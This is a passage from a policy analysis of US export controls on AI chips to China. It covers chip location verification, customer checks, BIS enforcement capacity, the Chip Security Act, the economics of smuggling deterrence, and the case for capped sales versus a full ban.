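Suppose a server in Singapore receives the signed reply after 8 milliseconds. The chip is within 800 kilometers, and probably much closer, since cables do not run straight and equipment along the way adds delay. It can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply after 40 milliseconds would prove very little, because the chip could be in China or in the next building on a congested network.

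The accuracy depends on how much the delay varies for honest chips, because the time limit has to allow for nearly all of their replies. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated this for chips that reply over 5G. With ordinary 5G, the limit had to be 39 milliseconds above the fastest reply, which leaves an uncertainty of about 3,900 kilometers. A low-latency form of 5G reduced the spread to 2.6 milliseconds, or 260 kilometers. That would be accurate enough to show that a chip in Malaysia is outside China, but not a chip in Hanoi, which is about 150 kilometers from the Chinese border. Their design also needs a radio inside the chip's package, and they simulated only one device per 5G cell.

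Checks that run over ordinary data center networks need no new hardware, and engineers have built a basic prototype for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chip's software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Ansari draws on the same study by Brass and Aarne but gives less than $1 million over several years for the whole system. Even $12.5 million is only about the price of five B300 servers on China's black market in October 2026.

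The method does not work while a chip is in a warehouse or on a ship. Officials would need to set a deadline for each chip's first reply so that they notice if a chip never comes online.

Nvidia already has a similar tool, Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require non-American "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialize in AI) to use it for BIS audits. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open source. It covers just over 100,000 chips, or half a percent of Epoch AI's worldwide total. Rajaraman and colleagues object that it runs as software under the operator's control. That matters less once Nvidia requires reports, because a missing report is then a reason to investigate. The announced requirement does not cover buyers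 outside the cloud business.

### Customer checks and usage records

A thorough identity check begins with documents showing the customer's registration, its owners and their shares, its directors, and what it wants the chips for. The seller or cloud provider compares the names with US government lists of restricted parties. Commercial software can also search company records for hidden links to those parties. The check relies on those records being accurate, and it covers the customer only on the day it is done, so it would miss a later change of owner or a second company using the same account.

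Under BIS guidance, a seller who sees warning signs must ask questions. The United States came close to a general identity requirement for cloud companies in 2023, when President Biden's executive order on AI called for American providers to verify foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

To measure a customer's use, a provider can multiply figures it already has for billing:

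operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

A developer that splits 6,000 H100s evenly among eight unrelated providers and runs them at 40% of peak speed for a year would perform 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but each provider would report only 9.4 × 10²⁴. Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining such reports through an exchange like the one banks use to share signs of fraud.

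The proposed twice-yearly reports seem too slow. Together, the 6,000 chips in this example can perform 10²⁵ operations in 49 days, so a training run could end months before anyone added up the reports.

Software can detect some of what billing records omit about the purpose of a customer's work. Ansari describes a program that recognized AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Nobody has systematically tested such software on customers who try to disguise their work. Detecting training would also do little to help BIS apply its exemption for recommender systems, because companies train those too.

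A meter inside the chip would reduce the need to trust the provider. The H100 already counts its operations and memory accesses, but Nvidia designed these counters for debugging, not to withstand tampering. One more tamper-resistant design puts a second processor in a sealed enclosure, where it monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip. Another spreads 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion transistors. Nobody has built a working prototype of either design. On Ansari's timetable, meters would not be widely used before mid-2032. Even then, they would count a chip's operations but not identify who ordered them.

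### BIS's staff and budget

BIS (2025) calls end-use checks, its visits to foreign buyers, a critical element of its work, but it has few people to make them. Mondaq's *More guards, no guides* reports that 25 export control officers are stationed abroad. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* reports that a single officer covers all of Southeast Asia and Australia, and that BIS relies on computer systems from 2006 and 2008.

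If each of the 25 officers visited two sites a week for 48 weeks, they would make 2,400 visits a year, and the one officer for Southeast Asia and Australia would make 96. These visits would have to cover every kind of controlled product, including aircraft parts and machine tools. BIS has approved almost 880,000 AI chips for China alone.

Funded positions at BIS rose from 403 in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO criticized BIS for having no long-term workforce plan. The budget for fiscal year 2026 was $235 million, less than $12 for each of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. For 2027 the administration asked Congress for $450 million. The planned additions include 290 more enforcement agents and 40 more officers abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. Torres Trade Law reports that enforcement funding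 would rise from $122 million to $301 million. It also reports that Kessler, the head of BIS, says investigators have more cases and leads than they can handle.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress the new agents would pay for themselves through fines. This may be true at first, while there are many violators with money in the United States. But agents who deter smuggling will collect fewer fines, so revenue is a poor measure of their success.

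Even 65 officers abroad could not visit every site regularly. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want BIS to start accrediting private auditors. An auditor the exporter chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would have to repeat some of the audits.

Paying informers could be a cheaper way to enforce the controls. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a reward program at BIS, and sent it to the House (Office of Senator Rounds, *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*). Informers would get 10% to 30% of the fines collected (New Kerala, *US Senate Passes Chips Smuggling Bill to Curb China Exports*, 2026). Smuggling on the present scale involves many brokers, drivers and clerks, any of whom might want the reward. But an informer would earn nothing if the government could not collect the fine.

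### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have some way of showing whether they have gone to a forbidden destination. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously on March 26, 2026, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026).

The Chip Security Act, often described as a chip-tracking bill, would not necessarily lead to tracking. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), lists the acceptable methods: periodic audits at the buyer's site, periodic certification by an American company that controls the chips, location checks by signal delay, or another method the commerce secretary approves. The March 2026 text also leaves the choice to the Commerce Department and gives it up to a year after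 enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could have time to prepare. The department could still insist on short notice, since the bill calls for "reliable verification."

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But less than three weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence for some customers, which makes his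 account more believable.

As of early December 2026, the Chip Security Act is not law. In July, sources expected the Senate to include it in the annual defense bill, along with the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Negotiators had not settled this by the end of November. On November 30, House Minority Leader Hakeem Jeffries said the defense bill should include restrictions to keep advanced American technology from China, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

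### The detection rate at which smuggling stops paying

Suppose a smuggler buys a server at the US list price and can sell it in China for m times that price. If officials catch the shipment, they seize the server and impose a fine of f times the list price. If the chance of this is p, the smuggler's expected profit, in multiples of the list price and ignoring other costs, is:

(1 − p) × m − 1 − p × f

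The profit falls to zero when:

p = (m − 1)/(m + f)

The table gives this break-even chance for three Chinese black-market markups, two on large H100 orders in 2024 and one on a B300 server in October 2026. US law allows civil fines of up to twice the transaction's value, which corresponds to the third column.

| Price in China | No fine | Fine of 2 × list price | Fine of 10 × list price |
|---|---|---|---|
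| 1.3 × list price | 23% | 9% | 3% |
| 2 × list price | 50% | 25% | 8% |
| 4.6 × list price | 78% | 55% | 25% |

Epoch AI assumed that prosecutors and journalists had discovered about a quarter of all diversion. If the government had imposed the maximum fine in every one of those cases, it would barely have removed the profit from diverting chips that resold at twice the list price. At October's prices, it would have had to catch more than half of all diverted shipments to do the same.

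The chance of punishment is surely lower than the chance of discovery. Investigators usually find a shipment after the chips have reached China. If the government confiscates the proceeds and adds the fine, the break-even figures stay the same, but if it can collect only a quarter of what it is owed, they all quadruple. In that case, a smuggler who sells at twice the list price and faces the maximum fine would still break even if discovery were certain. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, called the penalties before the Trump administration "anemic," but larger fines do little against a trader with no assets that American courts can reach. For employees of American server companies, prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

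Arrests also raise the markup by driving some smugglers out, which makes the trade more profitable for those who remain. Smuggling stops only when the chance of punishment exceeds the break-even figure at the highest price any buyer will pay. Some B300 servers sold for up to six times the list price in November, so that figure is at least 63% under the maximum fine.

Legal sales lower the detection rate the government needs to deter smuggling. In the invented market from the theory section, a chip that costs 30 sells for 75 under a ban and 60 under a cap of 300. With a fine of twice the legal price, smuggling breaks even when the chance of getting caught is 33% under the ban and 25% under the cap. The cap therefore makes enforcement easier unless legal sales hide smuggling well enough to reduce the real chance of getting caught by more than a quarter.

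### Requirements by instrument

| Instrument | Information required | Weakest point | Who has to provide or check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on sales | whether any restricted chip is in a forbidden place | no American inspections in China and few elsewhere | BIS, with the governments of third countries |
| Cap on sales | number and TPP of chips sold to each buyer | related companies that appear to be separate buyers | exporters report, BIS adds up |
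| Cap on holdings | owner and location of every chip, including resales and retirements | transfers abroad that nobody reports | owners report, BIS or auditors check |
| Tariff | proof of payment and an honest value | chips that never pass the payment point | importers pay, US customs checks |
| Limit on cloud use | the real customer and its total use across providers | nobody combines the providers' records | cloud providers report, BIS adds up |

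## The arguments for capped sales and for a full ban

A rule that BIS can enforce may still be the wrong rule. The case for selling China a capped number of chips rests on five premises:

- Legal sales displace smuggled chips.
- They keep Chinese buyers dependent on American products.
- They slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers.
- They bring revenue and leverage.
- A cap keeps China's total computing power at a safe level.

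The case for a full ban rests on four:

- Computing power limits what Chinese developers can do.
- China cannot make enough chips to fill the gap soon.
- Caps grow under lobbying.
- A simple rule is easier to enforce.

### Whether legal chips displace smuggled ones

IFP assumes that legal sales would stop smuggling only if the legal chips were of the same generation as the smuggled ones. In its forecasts, China would stop smuggling Nvidia's Blackwell chips if it could legally buy the B30A, a less powerful Blackwell model that President Trump decided not to let Nvidia export. If China could buy only the older H200, IFP expects it to keep smuggling Blackwells.

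The premise that legal sales displace smuggling has some support from the period when Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800, because little smuggling is known from that time. But those chips were nearly as good as the banned originals, while an H200 has just 28% of a B300's total processing performance (TPP), so H200 sales probably displace smuggling at a lower rate. Only about 40,000 H200s reached mainland China under the licensed sales of 2026, too few to settle the question.

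Even if legal sales ended smuggling, China could still have far more computing power as a result. IFP estimates that B30A sales would shrink the American lead in computing power produced in 2026 from 31:1 to less than 4:1. In its most aggressive scenario, China would take a small lead.

### Dependence on American products

Officials in the Trump administration hold this premise. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by pointing out that the H20 was Nvidia's "fourth-best" chip, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026). In a 2025 letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on China also accepted the aim of keeping China dependent on US hardware, although its chairman, John Moolenaar, opposed the H20 sales. The idea is that developers write their programs with CUDA, Nvidia's software for its chips, and would have to rewrite and retest them to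 use Huawei's chips.

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites DeepSeek's assessment that a viable Chinese alternative was years away. But in April 2026, DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model, optimized for Huawei's Ascend chips. Cunningham notes in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* that Huawei did not specify which stage of training used its hardware. DeepSeek may still have needed Nvidia chips for the most expensive stage.

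Just Security makes the best objection, that any lock-in will be brief. Huawei is paying for technology that would let CUDA work with other companies' chips. Once that technology is good enough, China could keep the American chips it has bought and add its own. Just Security prefers renting computing power to China over selling it chips. Beijing can also limit dependence directly, as it did when it kept most licensed H200s out of the mainland.

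### Competition with Chinese chipmakers

Jensen Huang says in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) that Nvidia had about 95% of the Chinese market before the controls and was "competing just fine." AI Frontiers also wants American companies to be able to compete with Huawei in China. Nvidia's share fell to 34% in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's was 28%, according to figures from the research firm IDC in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026) reports that Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in those six months, 44% fewer than a year earlier. If IDC measures market share by the number of chips shipped, Huawei shipped about 560,000.

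IDC's Nvidia figure is hard to reconcile with the company's accounts, because licensed H200 shipments began only in the quarter that ended in July. The figure may include weaker models, dealers' stocks or smuggled chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese chips now have more than half of China's market. By either measure, Chinese chipmakers have gained many customers since the ban.

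H200 sales would not necessarily slow Chinese chipmakers down. IFP argues that Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so American chips would add to China's computing power without taking much business from Huawei. Beijing also protects Huawei's sales. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* reports pressure on Chinese suppliers to cover up to 80% of domestic demand. IFP's objection will weaken as Chinese output grows and Huawei has to compete for customers, but American companies could win those customers only if Beijing let them compete.

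### Revenue and leverage

Huang told the Associated Press that the United States should protect its security but also "maximize our exports," and President Trump made a 25% share of sales a condition of allowing the H200. These sales would be small for Nvidia. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the 50% rule would let Nvidia export about 787,500 H200s, and reports that Chinese customers ordered them at around $27,000 each. Selling all of them would bring in $21 billion, less than a fifth of the $115.8 billion in revenue Nvidia reported for a single quarter. A 25% tariff on the full price would raise $5.3 billion. Nvidia's revenue forecast has excluded licensed sales to China since November, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

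Chip sales give Washington less leverage than rentals do, because nobody can switch off a chip after delivery. A threat to stop future sales is also weak when the buyer's own government is rejecting the chips.

### American and Chinese computing power under a cap

AI Frontiers argues that a cap can keep China's total computing power at a safe level if the government sets it by the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It put that ratio at between 9 and 12 to 1 in April 2026 and suggested aiming for 8 or 9 to 1, which would allow some sales. Moolenaar proposed a stricter limit that would hold China's total to 10% of the American total, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar Proposes New Framework to Keep China Dependent on AI*.

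The table gives a rough calculation of how H200 exports would change the ratio for computing power added in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s this year and Huawei 880,000. The calculation assumes that 75% of Nvidia's output goes to the United States and that smugglers bring China the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, the same amount Epoch AI estimates for 2025. It leaves out rented chips and all other chipmakers.

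| H200s exported | China's new H100 equivalents | US-to-China ratio | Ratio if each H200 delays US chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.36 million | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 130,000 (the most Nvidia is likely to have sold by October) | 1.49 million | 11.6 | 11.4 |
| 787,500 (the cap, as estimated by IFP) | 2.15 million | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| 2 million (reported Chinese orders) | 3.36 million | 5.1 | 4.1 |

Without smuggling, the ratio in the first row would be about 20, close to the lower end of IFP's range of 21 to 49. For unlimited H200 sales, IFP expects a ratio of 1.3 to 4.0 if American companies calculate with 8-bit numbers, and 2.1 to 6.7 if they make full use of Blackwell's faster 4-bit format.

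A serious practical problem with a ratio target is that nobody knows the current ratio. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, a ratio of roughly 7 to 1. AI Frontiers and Moolenaar would both allow some sales at 12 to 1 but none at 7 to 1. Uncertainty about smuggling is enough to change whether sales would be allowed. If the United States had 72% of the world's 22 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, Epoch AI's range for smuggled chips puts the ratio between 5.7 and 10.6. AI Frontiers acknowledges that mistakes would have lasting effects because chips stay in use for years, and says officials have to decide which kind of error they would rather make.

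The present rule does not use such a ratio, and its 50% limit seems poorly matched to the licenses. IFP estimates that the limit would let AMD export only about 29,600 MI325Xs, a small fraction of what BIS approved.

### Chips that American buyers could lose

The last column of the table uses IFP's estimate that making 100,000 H200s for China could delay about 75,000 B200s. Both chips use the same type of high-bandwidth memory, but an H200 needs six stacks and a B200 needs eight, so the memory for one H200 would have supplied three quarters of a B200. For each H200 made for China, the United States would therefore lose 0.75 × 36,000 = 27,000 TPP, which is 1.7 times the 15,800 TPP that China would gain.

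The estimate assumes memory supply is completely fixed, so IFP presents it as a maximum. If memory makers could replace half of what the H200s used, the number of delayed B200s would fall to 37,500, and the American loss would be slightly smaller than China's gain. Supply in 2026 seems close to fixed. All three large memory makers have sold their output for the year, and Micron said it could meet only half to two thirds of demand. In March, Nvidia reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips, which suggests the two compete for capacity.

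Nvidia already had about 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, more than five times what it has probably sold to China since. IFP found only weak evidence that selling this stock would leave American buyers short, although some of them might want H200s at the Chinese price. It is mainly concerned about the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made in early 2026, because making them could have delayed up to 187,500 B200s.

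### How much computing power limits Chinese developers

Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argues for denying them chips because a model's abilities depend on the computing power that goes into it. The House Select Committee on China (2025) calls total computing power the "single most decisive factor" in advanced AI. Anthropic cites Epoch AI's finding that since late 2021, the computing power used for training has grown fivefold each year among American developers and threefold among Chinese developers. If this continued for three years, the ratio of American to Chinese computing power for training would grow by a factor of 4.6.

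Anthropic credits export controls for the difference, but they can't explain all of it. The slowdown in China began almost a year before the first controls, and Nvidia could sell the A800 and H800 there until October 2023.

The strongest objection is that developers need less computing power each year for the same result. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A developer with less computing power can therefore catch up with an older model by waiting:

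delay in years = ln(k) / ln(g)

Here k is the leader's advantage in computing power and g is the yearly improvement in efficiency. The formula assumes that both developers learn new methods at the same time and that the follower's computing power does not grow. With a sevenfold advantage, the delay is 21 months if g is 3 and less than 6 months if g is 60. A ban that halved the follower's computing power would add between two and eight months to the delay.

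Moonshot's Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models in July 2026, which fits the shorter estimates. If Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips, as a White House official alleged, K3 is also evidence that Chinese developers still need them. Whether a few months matter depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Anthropic said in 2025 that the first nation to develop powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, would gain a lasting strategic advantage. Someone who expects slower change has less reason to make sacrifices for a short delay.

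Developers also need chips to serve customers, and better methods do not remove that need. A Chinese company with fewer chips could match an American model but still have to offer it to fewer users.

### China's own chip supply

McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, argues that the controls should stay because Huawei can't catch up with Nvidia. Production estimates support his argument. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts Huawei's output at 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025.

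| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

Huawei's main constraint is memory. Epoch AI estimates that of its 1.5 million chips in 2026, 510,000 rely on stockpiled or smuggled high-bandwidth memory, 750,000 use a slower type, and only 240,000 use high-bandwidth memory made in China. The stockpile will probably run out this year, and with Chinese memory alone, Huawei's computing output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much suitable memory as China produced in 2028, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

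Such forecasts can be badly wrong. The Trump administration estimated that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025, a quarter of what outside analysts later found. The comparison also matters less for running finished models, which depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory. If Huawei's best new chip, the Ascend 950DT, costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it provides as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300. China could run many useful models on its own chips even if it fell far behind in total computing power.

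### Lobbying and simple rules

The premise that lobbying raises caps follows from Anne Krueger's work on the competition for valuable licenses. Once a cap exists, some companies profit if it is raised. Japan's limit on car exports to the United States rose by 37% between 1981 and 1985. The H20 was the most powerful chip Nvidia could legally sell to China until President Trump approved the H200, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang.

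But bans give companies a reason to lobby too, and the H20 ban lasted only from April to July 2025. The European refrigerant quota has fallen since 2015 because the law set the reductions in advance. Lobbying may be easier when officials are free to change a limit, whether the limit is zero or 800,000. A cap written into law with a fixed schedule could last longer than a ban that the president can lift.

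Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's argument for prohibitions supports the view that simple rules are easier to enforce, and a ban needs less bookkeeping than a cap. But American officials cannot look for banned chips inside China, and the US ban has become complicated. BIS has had to define performance thresholds, foreign subsidiaries and "significant" remote access, and each definition has led to disputes or new ways around the rule. If some sales were legal, a lower detection rate would also be enough to deter smugglers.

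### A tariff alone, or auctioned licenses

With a tariff and no cap, anyone in China could buy an H200 by paying the charge. The present 25% rate would restrict very little. If an H200 sells for $27,000 and is worth $64,000 in China, as a university tender in October suggested, the charge would have to exceed $37,000 to deter that buyer. Nvidia could also pay the 25% out of its profit. Officials would have to keep raising the rate as demand grew, and a tariff would not stop a military supplier willing to pay it.

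Auctioning the licenses under a cap would make it harder for officials to favor particular companies. But Nvidia's market power would leave licenses sold to Chinese buyers almost worthless, and if sellers bid instead, Nvidia and AMD would be nearly the only bidders. Charging for permission to export would also raise the same constitutional objection as the H20 fee.

An auction's efficiency is a drawback for chip controls. When Khandelwal and colleagues simulated auctions for China's clothing export licenses, the most productive exporters won. In a chip auction, the highest bidders would probably be the developers with the best use for the chips, the ones Washington most wants to hold back. The government could exclude some bidders, but it would still need the customer checks it uses now. Beijing could also keep the price low by choosing a single company to bid for all Chinese buyers.

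### Selling only older generations

The Trump administration has reportedly considered allowing sales of chips about 18 months behind the best available. Such a rule would limit the quality of each chip but not the number sold. Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the number matters far more, because developers need many chips for research and serving customers as well as for training. IFP calculates that a training cluster of H200s costs about 50% more than an equally powerful one with B300s. For a buyer with enough money and electricity, the rule would therefore work much like a 50% tax that raises no revenue.

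An alternative is to tie the limit to what China can make. *Moolenaar Introduces SCALE Act to Create Objective Chip Export Standards*, from the House Select Committee on China, describes a bill that would allow exports of chips with up to 110% of the performance of those an adversary can produce at scale. The limit would depend on which chip officials used as the benchmark. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a TPP of about 12,000, so using it would set the limit at about 13,200, too low to allow the H200. But Epoch AI reports that the leading 910Cs used processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If officials decided that China could make only the weaker Ascend 950 at scale, the limit would drop to about 8,800.

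This approach keeps American progress from automatically raising the limit, and it would give Chinese buyers more chips but little else that they could not get at home. Because China is short of chips, the limit would still need to be paired with a cap on quantity. Moolenaar's earlier proposal included both, but the SCALE Act leaves out the 10% cap on total computing power.

### The instruments and the five goals

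| Instrument | Lead in total computing power | Limiting one cluster | Denying particular users | Knowing where chips are | Preparing for international limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | strongest, less smuggling | indirect | all Chinese users, but smugglers ignore it | poor | leaves hidden chips |
| Fixed cap | limits yearly additions | only with extra conditions | through licenses | good for legal chips | adds chips, but with records |
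| Cap by ratio | direct, if estimates are right | only with extra conditions | through licenses | requires a national count | develops counting methods |
| Tariff alone | weak when demand grows | none | none | payment records only | little help |
| Auctioned licenses | same as a fixed cap | may favor large clusters | by excluding bidders | good for legal chips | same as a fixed cap |
| Older chips only | weak | none | none | only with licenses | little help |

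Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of newly sold AI chips grows about 2.5-fold a year worldwide, so a cap fixed in total processing performance (TPP) would fall to 40% of its original share of new supply after a year.

The gap between two countries' largest clusters can differ greatly from the gap in their total computing power. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. That is 7% of the world's largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which therefore has about 1.2 million. The ratio between the two sites is 14 to 1, twice the ratio of the two countries' total computing power.

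None of the sales instruments controls how buyers combine their chips. The 150,000 chips that BIS approved for Tencent equal about 174,000 H100s, so a single cluster of them would be more than twice as powerful as Horinger. All the chips that BIS approved for China would make a cluster about four fifths the size of Colossus 2. If they were divided equally among 20 sites, each site would have fewer than 50,000 H100 equivalents. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) finds that the growth in training came mainly from larger individual supercomputers, so a government worried about the most advanced models would have to limit the size of clusters as well as sales. Methods for training across several sites make that limit less reliable.

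### International limits that bind every party

An export cap restricts one country to benefit another, so the restricted country has a strong incentive to evade it. Some researchers propose limits that would also apply to the United States. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agreement under which states would ban training runs above a set amount of computation. They would move all large clusters into monitored data centers, track new chips from the factory and let other states verify compliance. Companies could keep running existing models.

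*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that includes quotas on chip production. A production quota would be easier to police than a sales quota because few factories make advanced chips. It would also create quota rent for the whole industry. Unless governments auctioned or taxed the quotas, chipmakers would profit from the limit, as Japanese automakers did from limits on their car exports.

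Al Ramiah and colleagues mention two figures that regulators could use as thresholds: 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster and 10²⁵ operations in total for a training run. The first is the combined rated speed of about 100,000 H100s, the size that Epoch AI gives for Colossus 1 in September 2024. At 40% of its rated speed, such a cluster would reach the second threshold in three days, so a limit on clusters can't replace a limit on training runs.

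Progress in AI methods would undermine both capped sales and a full ban. At the rates Barnett cites, a developer could match this year's largest permitted model next year with between a third and a sixtieth of the computation. States would have to keep lowering the computation threshold or restrict research, and Barnett thinks research restrictions would be hard to verify. Training a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it, so limiting large clusters would no longer contain a dangerous model once people had copied it.

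Smuggled chips are a particular problem for such an agreement because other governments may have no record of them. If a tenth of the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate were in one hidden data center, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 44 days. Legal sales would leave better records, but they would also increase the number of chips in China to account for. The United States would have to accept inspections too, including of military data centers, and neither government has agreed to anything like that.
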